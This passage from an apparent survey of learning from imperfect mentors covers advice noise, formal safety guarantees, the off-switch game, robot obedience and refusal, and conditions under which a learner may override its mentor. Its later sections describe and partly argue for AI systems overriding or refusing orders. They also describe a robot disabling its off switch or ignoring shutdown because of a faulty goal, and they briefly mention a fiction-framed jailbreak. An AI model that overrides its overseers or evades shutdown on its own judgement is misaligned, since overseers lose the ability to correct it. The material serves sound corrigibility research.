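Only the +16% and the −6% are statistically significant. Deep Policy Shaping was given the true C in every case, and errors were equally likely in all states. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong C for later work. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports successful learning in three tasks with up to 40% of comments wrong. By Angluin and Laird's multiplier, a learner needs about 25 times as many comments when 40% of them are wrong at random.

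### Reading silence

Advisors don't comment on everything. If an advisor stays silent after 40% of the best actions and 20% of the others, silence doubles the odds that an action was best. If the two rates are equal, silence carries no information, and Advise ignores it.

Cederborg and colleagues had 26 teachers watch recorded Pac-Man games and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The teachers were silent about 30% of the time. Advise then used their comments, with C set to 0.7, while a new agent learned over 1,000 games. The table gives the agent's average score on two boards.

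| Source of comments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as criticism | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated advisor because it recognized only one way of winning and marked other good moves as wrong. Telling people that silence meant approval made their comments less useful, presumably because they pressed the "correct" key less often.

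Counting silence as approval raised the scores, even when the teachers had been told that it would count as criticism. People may stay silent when they are satisfied. But the recorded games contained mostly sensible moves, and labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". The result may therefore not hold for a learner that plays badly. A trainer could check what silence means by measuring how often the advisor stays silent after actions of known quality.

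The meaning of silence can also change during training. Cederborg and colleagues cite evidence that people stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) adds that people's experience of training pets affects how they give feedback.

### Stored advice and fading advice

A learner can save the advisor's time by storing each suggestion and reusing it whenever the state recurs. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) describes this as effective when exact states are likely to reappear. But storing a single suggestion per state turns random errors into systematic ones, because the learner repeats a wrong suggestion on every visit. If mentor A gives one suggestion for each of the 21 states in the junction task, there is a 66% chance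 that at least one is wrong. Storing the full count of comments avoids this problem, provided the learner keeps asking for advice.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that storing wrong advice can prevent a learner from ever reaching the best policy. It suggests either identifying and discarding the wrong advice or discarding all advice after a while. Discarding everything also works against mentor B, because nobody has to recognise the mistake, but the learner loses the good advice too. In Scherf and colleagues' tests, fading advice out early wasted useful suggestions, while fading it out late kept the learner following wrong ones.

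Deep Policy Shaping gradually reduces the influence of advice by keeping the network's output between 0.5 − β and 0.5 + β and shrinking β over time. At β = 0.25, the comments can favour one of two exits by at most 3 to 1, however many approvals that exit has received. As β approaches zero, the learner relies on its own estimates instead.

### Language models as advisors

Recent work replaces the human advisor with a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) has the model write an advice policy as a short program, based on a task description. This takes only a few requests to the model, but the program may be poor, and its mistakes will usually be systematic.

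Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, let the advisor's uncertainty set its influence. They trained BERT, a small language model, to copy a planning program in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step they run the model eight times with random parts switched off and average its predictions. The final policy is

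(1 − H) · advisor's policy + H · learner's policy,

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided).

| Method | Success, 4×4 grid | Success, 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Advisor without uncertainty estimates | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Advisor fades out on a fixed schedule | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| No advisor | 5.9% | 0% |

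These figures come from one random seed, and the advisor chose the same action as the planner 99% of the time, so the test shows little about bad advice. The formula also doesn't account for the results of following the advice. Suppose a language model shares B's belief and assigns 99% probability to the wrong exit. H is then 0.08, and the combined policy takes the wrong exit 91% of the time, even if the learner's own policy never would.

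Requests to a language model also take time and money. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the number of comments needed by requesting them where the learner's choice is most uncertain. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because advice is worth requesting only if it could change the decision. Suppose a learner is 70% sure that the left exit is correct. One suggestion from an advisor with C = 0.8 raises its chance of choosing correctly to 80%. With C = 0.55, the learner would still choose left even if the advisor suggested right, so the request would be wasted.

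## What safety guarantees inherit from a mentor's mistakes

To check an advisor against outcomes, somebody has to make a mistake at least once, and on a real road that first mistake may wreck the car. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of the problem. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it takes action a, but action b moves it permanently to a state with no reward, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In a second world, the two actions swap roles. The agent can't tell which world it is in before its first move, so no method does well in both.

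Agents that insist on finding the best policy anyway come to harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are then in. Such an agent can never rule out that trying some action once more would bring maximum reward for ever, so it keeps trying everything. Unless nearly maximum reward from then on really is attainable, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible.

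The alternative is to let a mentor do the exploring. The agent hands over control for a step, watches what the mentor does, and needs the mentor less and less as it learns.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a list of world-models, which are programs that predict what each action leads to. The list may be infinite, and the true world must be on it. Each model has a weight that rises or falls as its predictions succeed or fail. At each step the agent does the following:

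1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their weights add up to more than β.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any kept model predicts.
3. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.

Suppose a familiar exit is worth 0.4 in every model, while an unfamiliar exit is worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 in models with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With β at 0.95 the agent keeps all three models, so it values the unfamiliar exit at 0.05, the lowest of the three, and takes the familiar one. With β at 0.8 it keeps only the first two, so it values the unfamiliar exit at 0.6 and takes it.

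An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so it also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor. It randomly draws one world-model and one mentor-model according to their weights, then calculates X, the reward the mentor would earn if both models were true. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y by more than Z, a positive number drawn at random each time. It also defers whenever Y is zero. For example, if X is 0.8, Y is 0.4 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20% of the time.

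Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their only assumption about the mentor is that its policy is on the agent's list. They have no bound on how long convergence takes, and the computation is infeasible for any rich list of models.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, imagine a doom model that matches the true world until E occurs and pays nothing ever after. While E has not occurred, the evidence can't separate the two, so the doom model keeps its weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the doom model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

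(1 − β) / (starting weight of the doom model).

If that weight is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999. The agent doesn't need a description of E, but some program of limited complexity must be able to recognise it.

The theorem does not cover events that the mentor has already caused. Once the mentor has caused E and rewards continue, the evidence refutes the doom model, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing E. If mentor A drives a hundred runs, A will probably have taken most of the wrong exits at least once. After that, only the agent's reward estimates keep it from taking those exits.

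The agent can also do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. They prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however pessimistic it is. They also expect the agent to outperform people, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that the evidence already makes 99% certain.

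### Deferring when there is something to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, also keeps weighted models of the world and of the mentor. It maximises its average expected reward over all the models instead of the worst case, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its probability of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min(1, (η/m) · I(m, k)).

I(m, k) is how much the agent expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps under the mentor's control. The sums run over every m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant set by the designer. The fractions add up to 1. Looking back k steps keeps the probability of deferring up once a stretch of deferring has begun, so the agent sometimes completes it.

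The agent's starting uncertainty is finite, so it has a finite amount to learn. If the probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, the agent would learn an infinite amount, so the probability must fall to zero. By then the agent accurately predicts the reward the mentor's policy would earn and drops any plan that earns less. In the limit, its expected future reward is therefore at least the mentor's.

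Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the mentor is near-optimal. They say that people must trust the mentor not to cause the harm they fear, because otherwise there is no point in handing exploration over to the mentor. Mentee also has no guarantee of overall safety, since it may generalise badly and end up in a disaster while following its own plan.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that impose a penalty of 30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three agents that explore on their own, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because its list of possible mentors included every policy of the type the mentor followed.

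The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent share a weakness because both compare what the agent and the mentor would earn from the agent's current position. If the agent has already wrecked the car, neither can earn anything from there, so the agent does as well as the mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that such a measure counts an agent that falls into a trap as successful.

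### Mentor B for ever

Suppose the junction runs continue forever, each takes the same time whether or not it succeeds, and a wrong turn affects only that run. Mentor B finishes 36% of them. An agent that copies B exactly has the same expected future reward as B at every moment and never needs to ask for help. It therefore meets the reward guarantees of both the pessimistic agent and Mentee, even though its success rate stays at 36% forever.

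36% is close to a ceiling for the pessimistic agent too. Cohen and Hutter's corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" shows that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. B never takes the right exit at the red sign, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never take it either. The agent can't tell whether B avoids an exit for good reason or by mistake, so it is equally cautious in both cases.

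### A mentor who sometimes gets it right

Kosoy obtains a stronger guarantee by assuming more about the mentor. Kosoy calls a mentor *ε-sane* if, in every state, it never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes a best long-run action with a probability above some ε greater than zero. Such a mentor can still perform poorly. If every action is safe, a mentor who chooses at random qualifies, and an agent that always deferred to it would keep losing reward forever.

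The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both where actions lead and how the mentor behaves. It regularly samples one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks that the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers, and defers to the mentor if the check fails. Since sane mentors never enter traps, an action that passes is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among those the agent still considers.

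Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. If γ is the discount per step, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + K) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where K is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. As γ approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the regret falls to zero.

In the endless junction task, mentor A meets both conditions, because no wrong turn is final and A takes the right exit 95% of the time. The agent's success rate therefore approaches 100%, although A finishes only 36% of runs. Mentor B fails the second condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. If B took the right exit at the red sign on even one visit in a hundred, the agent's success rate would again be guaranteed to approach 100%. The bound on regret would be about 2.4 times as large as with A, and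 reducing it to A's level would take a horizon about 33 times as long.

A rare fatal mistake undermines this theorem more than frequent harmless ones do. If a wrong turn wrecked the car for good, A would enter a trap on 5% of visits and would no longer be sane. An agent that assumed A was still sane could treat A's wrong exits as safe because A sometimes takes them.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

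Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding an irreparable error at that step. The product of these payoffs over T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They want the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's to shrink to zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also shrinks to zero.

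In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct answer. An agent that asks so rarely never learns the answer for most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over enough steps the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

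The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn, and if using the mentor's answer for one situation x′ in another situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between them. The agent runs a standard learning program that predicts the mentor's answers. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has given that same answer in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. The learning program limits how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much payoff each departure can lose.

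The agent never observes payoffs, so its observations cannot show that mentor B is wrong at the red sign. The theorem requires the mentor's policy to give one fixed answer in each situation. B meets this condition, but mentor A does not because its answers vary.

The mentor's small risks accumulate in the same way. A mentor who is safe on 99.9% of steps completes 1,000 steps safely 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time, so a guarantee that the learner will be nearly as safe as the mentor is worth little over the longer run. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost-always-safe mentor exists.

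The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in worlds with irreversible actions. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state, so an early crash counts against the agent for the rest of the run. Both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, the number of steps. The agent can still ask many questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions for the catastrophe problem grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10.

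### Copying only what the demonstrator would surely do

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop rewards and aim for events to unfold much as they would have under the demonstrator. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. With the remaining probability, it hands control to the demonstrator. For example, if one model gives the left exit 95% and the right exit 5%, and another gives them 80% and 20%, the imitator goes left with probability 80%, goes right with probability 5%, and hands over control with probability 15%.

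As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. It may also ask the demonstrator to act, with probability θ, so an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. If θ never exceeds 1%, an event that depends on 100 decisions can become at most 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times as likely. A disaster with a 0.1% chance under the demonstrator then has at most about a 0.27% chance under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar bound without assuming that θ stays small, and they show that θ shrinks to zero.

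In a toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for clients who leave if the choices stop suiting them. The imitator asked for help on about 490 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 trials.

The bound is useful only for events that the demonstrator makes unlikely. B fails 64% of runs, so the theorem gives no protection against failing at the red sign. It also doesn't guarantee improvement, even when the mentor is merely careless. The imitator's choices approach the demonstrator's probabilities, including those of mistakes, so an imitator of A ends up near 36% too.

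### What each theorem needs from the mentor

In this table, the *floor* is the performance that the theorem guarantees in the long run.

| Result | Assumed of the mentor | Mentor is worse by a fixed amount | Mentor sometimes takes an irreversible action | Mentor never tries the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Policy is on the agent's list | Floor falls by that amount | Protection against that event lapses once the mentor has caused it | Floor stays at the mentor's level; a very pessimistic agent avoids the action too |
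| Mentee | Policy is on the agent's list | Floor falls by that amount | The lost reward drops out of the comparison | Floor stays at the mentor's level; the agent may try the action itself |
| Delegative learning | Never enters a trap, and takes a best action with probability above ε | Floor stays at the best policy; only ε affects the bound | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Asking for help | One fixed answer per situation, learnable, and similar in similar situations | Floor falls by that amount | Floor falls as the mentor's own risks add up | Floor stays at the mentor's level |
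| Online imitation | Policy is on the imitator's list | Imitator approaches the worse policy | Bound weakens as the event becomes likelier under the mentor | Imitator doesn't choose the action either |

A trainer can sometimes improve the guarantee in the last column by changing who answers requests for help. Suppose a coin toss sends each request in the endless junction task to A or B. The two then act as one mentor who takes the right exit at the red sign 47.5% of the time. This meets Kosoy's conditions, so the guarantee improves from nothing with B alone to the best possible policy. The pessimistic agent and Mentee would only have to match the pair, which finishes 40% of its runs.

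## When a learner may override a mentor it judges mistaken

These guarantees cover agents that either act alone or hand over control, not a learner that thinks its mentor has named the wrong exit. A learner *overrides* its mentor when it acts on its own judgement against what the mentor did, advised or ordered. Whether this leads to a better result depends on how often each of them is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

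### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Suppose a junction has two exits. The learner picks the right one 97% of the time, the mentor picks it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 4.85% + 2.85% = 7.7% of decisions.

When the learner and mentor disagree, the learner is right in 4.85/7.7 = 63% of cases. It errs on only 3% of all decisions, but on 37% of those where it disagrees with the mentor and so could override it. So a learner that was 97% sure of its exit should be only 63% sure once the mentor names the other one.

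Overriding pays only if a wrong override costs less than 4.85/2.85 = 1.7 times what a right one gains. For a learner with accuracy p and a mentor with accuracy q, the limit is

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

A small overestimate of the learner's accuracy can change whether it should override its mentor. If its true accuracy is 94%, it is right in 45% of disagreements, and the limit falls to 0.8. A learner with 94% accuracy has a 14% chance of getting at least 97 of 100 decisions right, so a short test may not reveal the overestimate. Learners that choose by estimated value also tend to favour actions whose value they have overestimated, so overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence.

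Shared errors widen the gap between a better learner and a worse one in how often each is right when it disagrees with the mentor. If a 95% accurate mentor and a 97% accurate learner are both wrong on the same 2% of decisions, they disagree on 4% of decisions, and the learner is right in 75% of those. A 94% accurate learner with the same 2% overlap is right in 43% of its disagreements. The shared errors never appear as disagreements, as with a learner cloned from mentor B.

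Averages can also hide where the mentor's errors are. Suppose B advises a learner that is 97% accurate at all 20 junctions, and 3.2% of B's advice is wrong, all of it at the red sign. The learner is right in 52% of all disagreements, which is close to chance, but it is right in all of those at the red sign and none of the others. A learner that could tell these cases apart should override B only at the red sign.

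### What waiting is worth to an uncertain learner

A learner may also be unsure what the mentor wants, in which case the mentor's veto is evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot planning an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once and earn U, switch itself off and earn 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

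A human who never errs allows the plan exactly when U is positive, so a robot that waits for the human's decision earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting therefore can't do worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision helps it reach its own goal.

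People make mistakes, so the researchers also consider a noisily rational human, who allows the plan with probability e^(βU)/(1 + e^(βU)). As before, a larger β means a more reliable person (the paper's β is the inverse of this one). The table shows the robot's expected reward when a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −2.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits, human with β = 1 | Waits, human with β = 3 | Waits, faultless human |
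|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

At 80% confidence the robot should wait even for the careless human. At 95% it should wait only for the more reliable ones, and at 99% only for the faultless one. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

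σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and a correction is a human decision that reverses the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch because the car can work out what to do and the toddler can't.

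The result depends on the robot's confidence being justified. If the robot is 99% sure of plans that are good only 80% of the time, it acts at once and earns an average reward of 0.40, whereas waiting for the human with β = 3 would have earned 0.76. Building in too much doubt also lowers the robot's reward, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

It also matters that the human's errors are random. If the human is on average less likely to allow better plans, the slope is negative and waiting never helps. Mentor B behaves this way at the red sign, allowing the wrong exit and vetoing the right one.

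The game has one step and one source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many steps, and at each step the agent either acts or asks. The agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so that incentive is only as reliable as those rewards.

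### How a wrong model reverses the gain from disobedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot loses by always obeying. In their model, a human who knows the goal gives an order at every step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as journey time and cost, and the robot infers the weights from all the orders so far.

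If the robot's beliefs are correct, choosing the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well on average as following the order, since the ordered action is one of the options. It does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational. The possible gain is larger with a less rational human, but the robot takes longer to reach it because it learns less about the goal from their orders. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when it is the best action.

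Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models of the human. A wrong value of β, which sets how careless the robot assumes the human is, did no harm to a robot that uses the weights that best fit the orders, because it only multiplies every weight by the same number and leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong β can mislead a robot that also starts with prior beliefs about the weights.

In simulations, missing features did more damage than extra ones. Suppose a mentor sends the learner by a longer road to avoid a school, but the learner's model includes only time and tolls. The learner takes the orders for slips and drives past the school. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and could earn less than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still gained in the long run.

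They propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the best-fitting weights should follow a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period and counts how often its model would have agreed with first orders. A share well below 100% suggests that the model is missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-round trial, this recovered much of what the faulty model had lost.

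Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that such a test would miss. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot would predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial, then perform the bad action afterwards.

Carey's main example is a programming error in the robot's goal. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants, while a safe action is always worth 1. In one robot in ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the robot computes 54 where the true value is −50. That robot prefers the risky action whatever the human wants, so no order can change its choice. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and no strategy gives the human a positive average payoff.

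Adding a shutdown instruction that the robot evaluates like any other order doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the instruction. Hard-coding obedience to shutdown does help. If the human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, a sound robot earns 1 before it can be stopped and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the robot can take a detour around the point where the button works. Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down fixes this if the detour leaves it slightly worse off, but not if it leaves it slightly better off.

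Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble but doesn't work through an example. It could happen in the off-switch game if the robot's prior gives U no chance of being negative. The robot would then never expect to gain by waiting, and no human decision could convince it that U is negative.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes researchers as debating whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. The two papers' results are compatible. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model gains by disobeying, but they recommend that robots err towards obedience for now. Carey argues that people use a shutdown button when the model has failed, so the button can't depend on the model. That argument is hard to answer for orders to stop, but weaker for orders to act, because a learner can refuse to act and remain under the mentor's control.

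### Deference as a rule

Some researchers therefore want deference that doesn't depend on the learner's estimates. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate this with a doctor who is confident that a patient needs an anaesthetic to sleep and expects the patient to refuse it. The law requires consent, so the doctor asks and accepts the refusal. In the off-switch game, a doctor this sure of being right would have no reason to ask, but here the doctor asks because the decision belongs to the patient.

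A fixed rule also has the practical benefit of keeping the check on the learner's plan separate from the learner's own calculations. If the learner defers only when it calculates that deferring is worthwhile, one error can spoil both its plan and its decision about whether to let someone check the plan. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to build this separation into the agent's goal by adding a small set of terms, including one for keeping the off switch working. The paper offers a proof for a one-step off-switch game in which the human and the machine see different things.

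Critch and Krueger also describe how a fixed rule can cause harm. If a system that runs a city's power grid shuts down because one person tells it to, people may die. Unlike the doctor's patient, who is deciding about their own body, the person at the grid is deciding for a whole city. A rule of deference therefore has to specify who decides, and for the grid that should probably be more than one person.

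### Between obeying and overriding

A learner that doubts an order has other options, the easiest of which is to ask again. The 97% learner can do this with mentor A, who makes independent slips 5% of the time. After a disagreement, A changes its answer in 62% of cases, and the learner's exit is then right 97% of the time. In the other 38%, A repeats its answer, and the learner's exit is right only 8% of the time. If the learner follows A's second answer, it chooses the wrong exit in 5% of disagreements, compared with 37% if it always overrides.

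A learner that treats mentor B's errors as slips will be 92% sure of the wrong exit after asking twice, so it needs to give B new information. It can explain the disagreement, for example by reporting that every recorded run that took B's exit ended there. B may then drop the false belief, or may reply with a fact the learner's model lacks, such as a school on the other road. That kind of gap made Milli and colleagues' robot wrongly disobey.

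The learner can also *decline*, meaning it neither carries out the order nor does anything else in its place. This can be better than either obeying or overriding. Suppose a correct turn scores 1, a wrong turn scores −2 and standing still scores 0. If the learner is right in 63% of its disagreements with the mentor, overriding scores −0.11 on average, obeying −0.89 and declining 0.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine must give reasons whenever it refuses, and that people must be able to overrule some refusals but not all:

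| Ground for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine, or a less efficient use of it | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |

The user must have the authority to overrule and must accept liability. Some of these entries are hard to defend. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. According to the table, its owner could force it to send them after a structured exchange of arguments, without the victims' consent. The paper also says that the owner of a robot guide dog shouldn't be able to order it into the path of a car, which conflicts with the second row.

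Repeated refusals can leave both parties stuck. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who sees hazards the leader can't and either obeys or blocks each action. The follower earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking any other. In what Hornig and Mirsky call *safety traps*, no sequence of safe actions leads to the goal, so the leader keeps proposing actions and the follower keeps earning rewards for blocking the harmful ones, without ever reaching the goal. They argue that if a safe path exists, a leader who can recognise the actions that reach the goal will get there. They assume that hazards don't change and acknowledge that real followers make mistakes.

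A learner that *pauses* postpones the decision whether to obey. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt when a command would break a safety rule, cites the writer Ira Chaleff's term for this, "pause and assess", and compares it to a guide dog waiting at the kerb until the road is clear. Pausing may be unsafe elsewhere, such as on a motorway. Critch and Krueger make the same point about shutdown, since a self-driving car or an aircraft that stops controlling itself may kill people. They recommend designing a *handoff*, in which the system brings itself to a state from which a person can safely take over.

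### How guide dogs disobey

Guide dogs are the usual example of *intelligent disobedience*, which means refusing a command to protect the person who gave it. The handler chooses the route, and American Kennel Club's *7 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Guide Dogs* explains that the dog looks for hazards the handler can't detect. At a crossing, according to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the "forward" command. If a car is turning or running a red light, the dog refuses until it is safe to cross. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the dog is expected to keep refusing however hard the handler urges it.

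Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose building a robot that can do this. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out their model, which has five steps:

1. *Global objectives.* Know the standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. *Local objectives.* Work out what the handler wants now, such as reaching the far pavement.
3. *Plan recognition.* Infer how the handler means to get there, such as by walking straight ahead.
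4. *Consistency check.* Test whether the plan serves both kinds of objective. A car in the crossing means that it doesn't.
5. *Mediation.* Suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

At the red sign, the learner's standing goal is to finish runs without a wreck, and B's immediate aim is to get past junction 7. B plans to take the exit B believes is right, but the recorded outcomes show that this plan doesn't fit that aim. The learner then explains, asks or declines. But if it has inferred that B likes the side road, it will see no conflict between the plan and the aim to resolve.

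An older list of tests for accepting an order, by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, has no such step. As Slavkovik and colleagues summarise it, the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, can do it now, has a duty to do it, and would break any norm by doing it. B's order passes all five tests, even though the turn won't get B where B wants to go.

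Guide dogs can also usually refuse safely, which a learner may not be able to do. A needless refusal usually just makes the handler wait briefly, while wrongly obeying may kill someone. If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a wait, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above about one in 10,000. The dog can therefore be wrong in nearly every refusal and still be worth listening to. A learner that takes a different exit from the one its mentor ordered can't assume that disobeying is safer, because its own exit may be the dangerous one.

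The dog also has to earn the right to refuse. Trainers teach refusal only after a dog has mastered ordinary obedience, according to Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025). They stage hazards, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly, give the command, and reward the dog for refusing. The trainer knows in each test whether the dog should refuse, so the result doesn't depend on the judgement of the dog or a blind handler. Most puppies bred by guide dog schools never become guide dogs (Faunalytics, *Let Me Lead*).

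Mirsky suggests keeping research on disobedient machines within similar limits at first. The machine and its users should share goals, designers should define exactly where it may act on its own, and people should keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people can turn a machine's ability to disobey against its purpose, as when users get a language model to ignore its safeguards by presenting a harmful request as fiction.

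### Conditions for an override

These arguments suggest what a trainer should establish before letting a learner act against its mentor. Neither party can check everything, because the mentor can't detect a false belief it still holds and the learner can't use its own confidence to test whether that confidence is justified.

| Condition | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| In this kind of situation, the learner is right often enough when the two disagree | A tester who knows the right answer, from staged cases, a simulator or a mentor with different habits |
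| People can undo a wrong override, or it costs little | Someone who knows the task and isn't responsible for the learner's score |
| The mentor has heard the learner's reason and had time to reply | A reviewer with a record of the exchange |
| The learner can't override an order to stop or hand over control | Engineers who can inspect a small, separate piece of code |
| Someone with authority has approved this kind of override in advance and accepts liability | The operator, or a regulator where other people bear the risk |

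Carey proposes the separate code in the fourth row as a stopping mechanism. It should be simple enough to verify and work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Carey adds that the learner must have no incentive to remove or avoid this mechanism, which inspecting the code can't guarantee.

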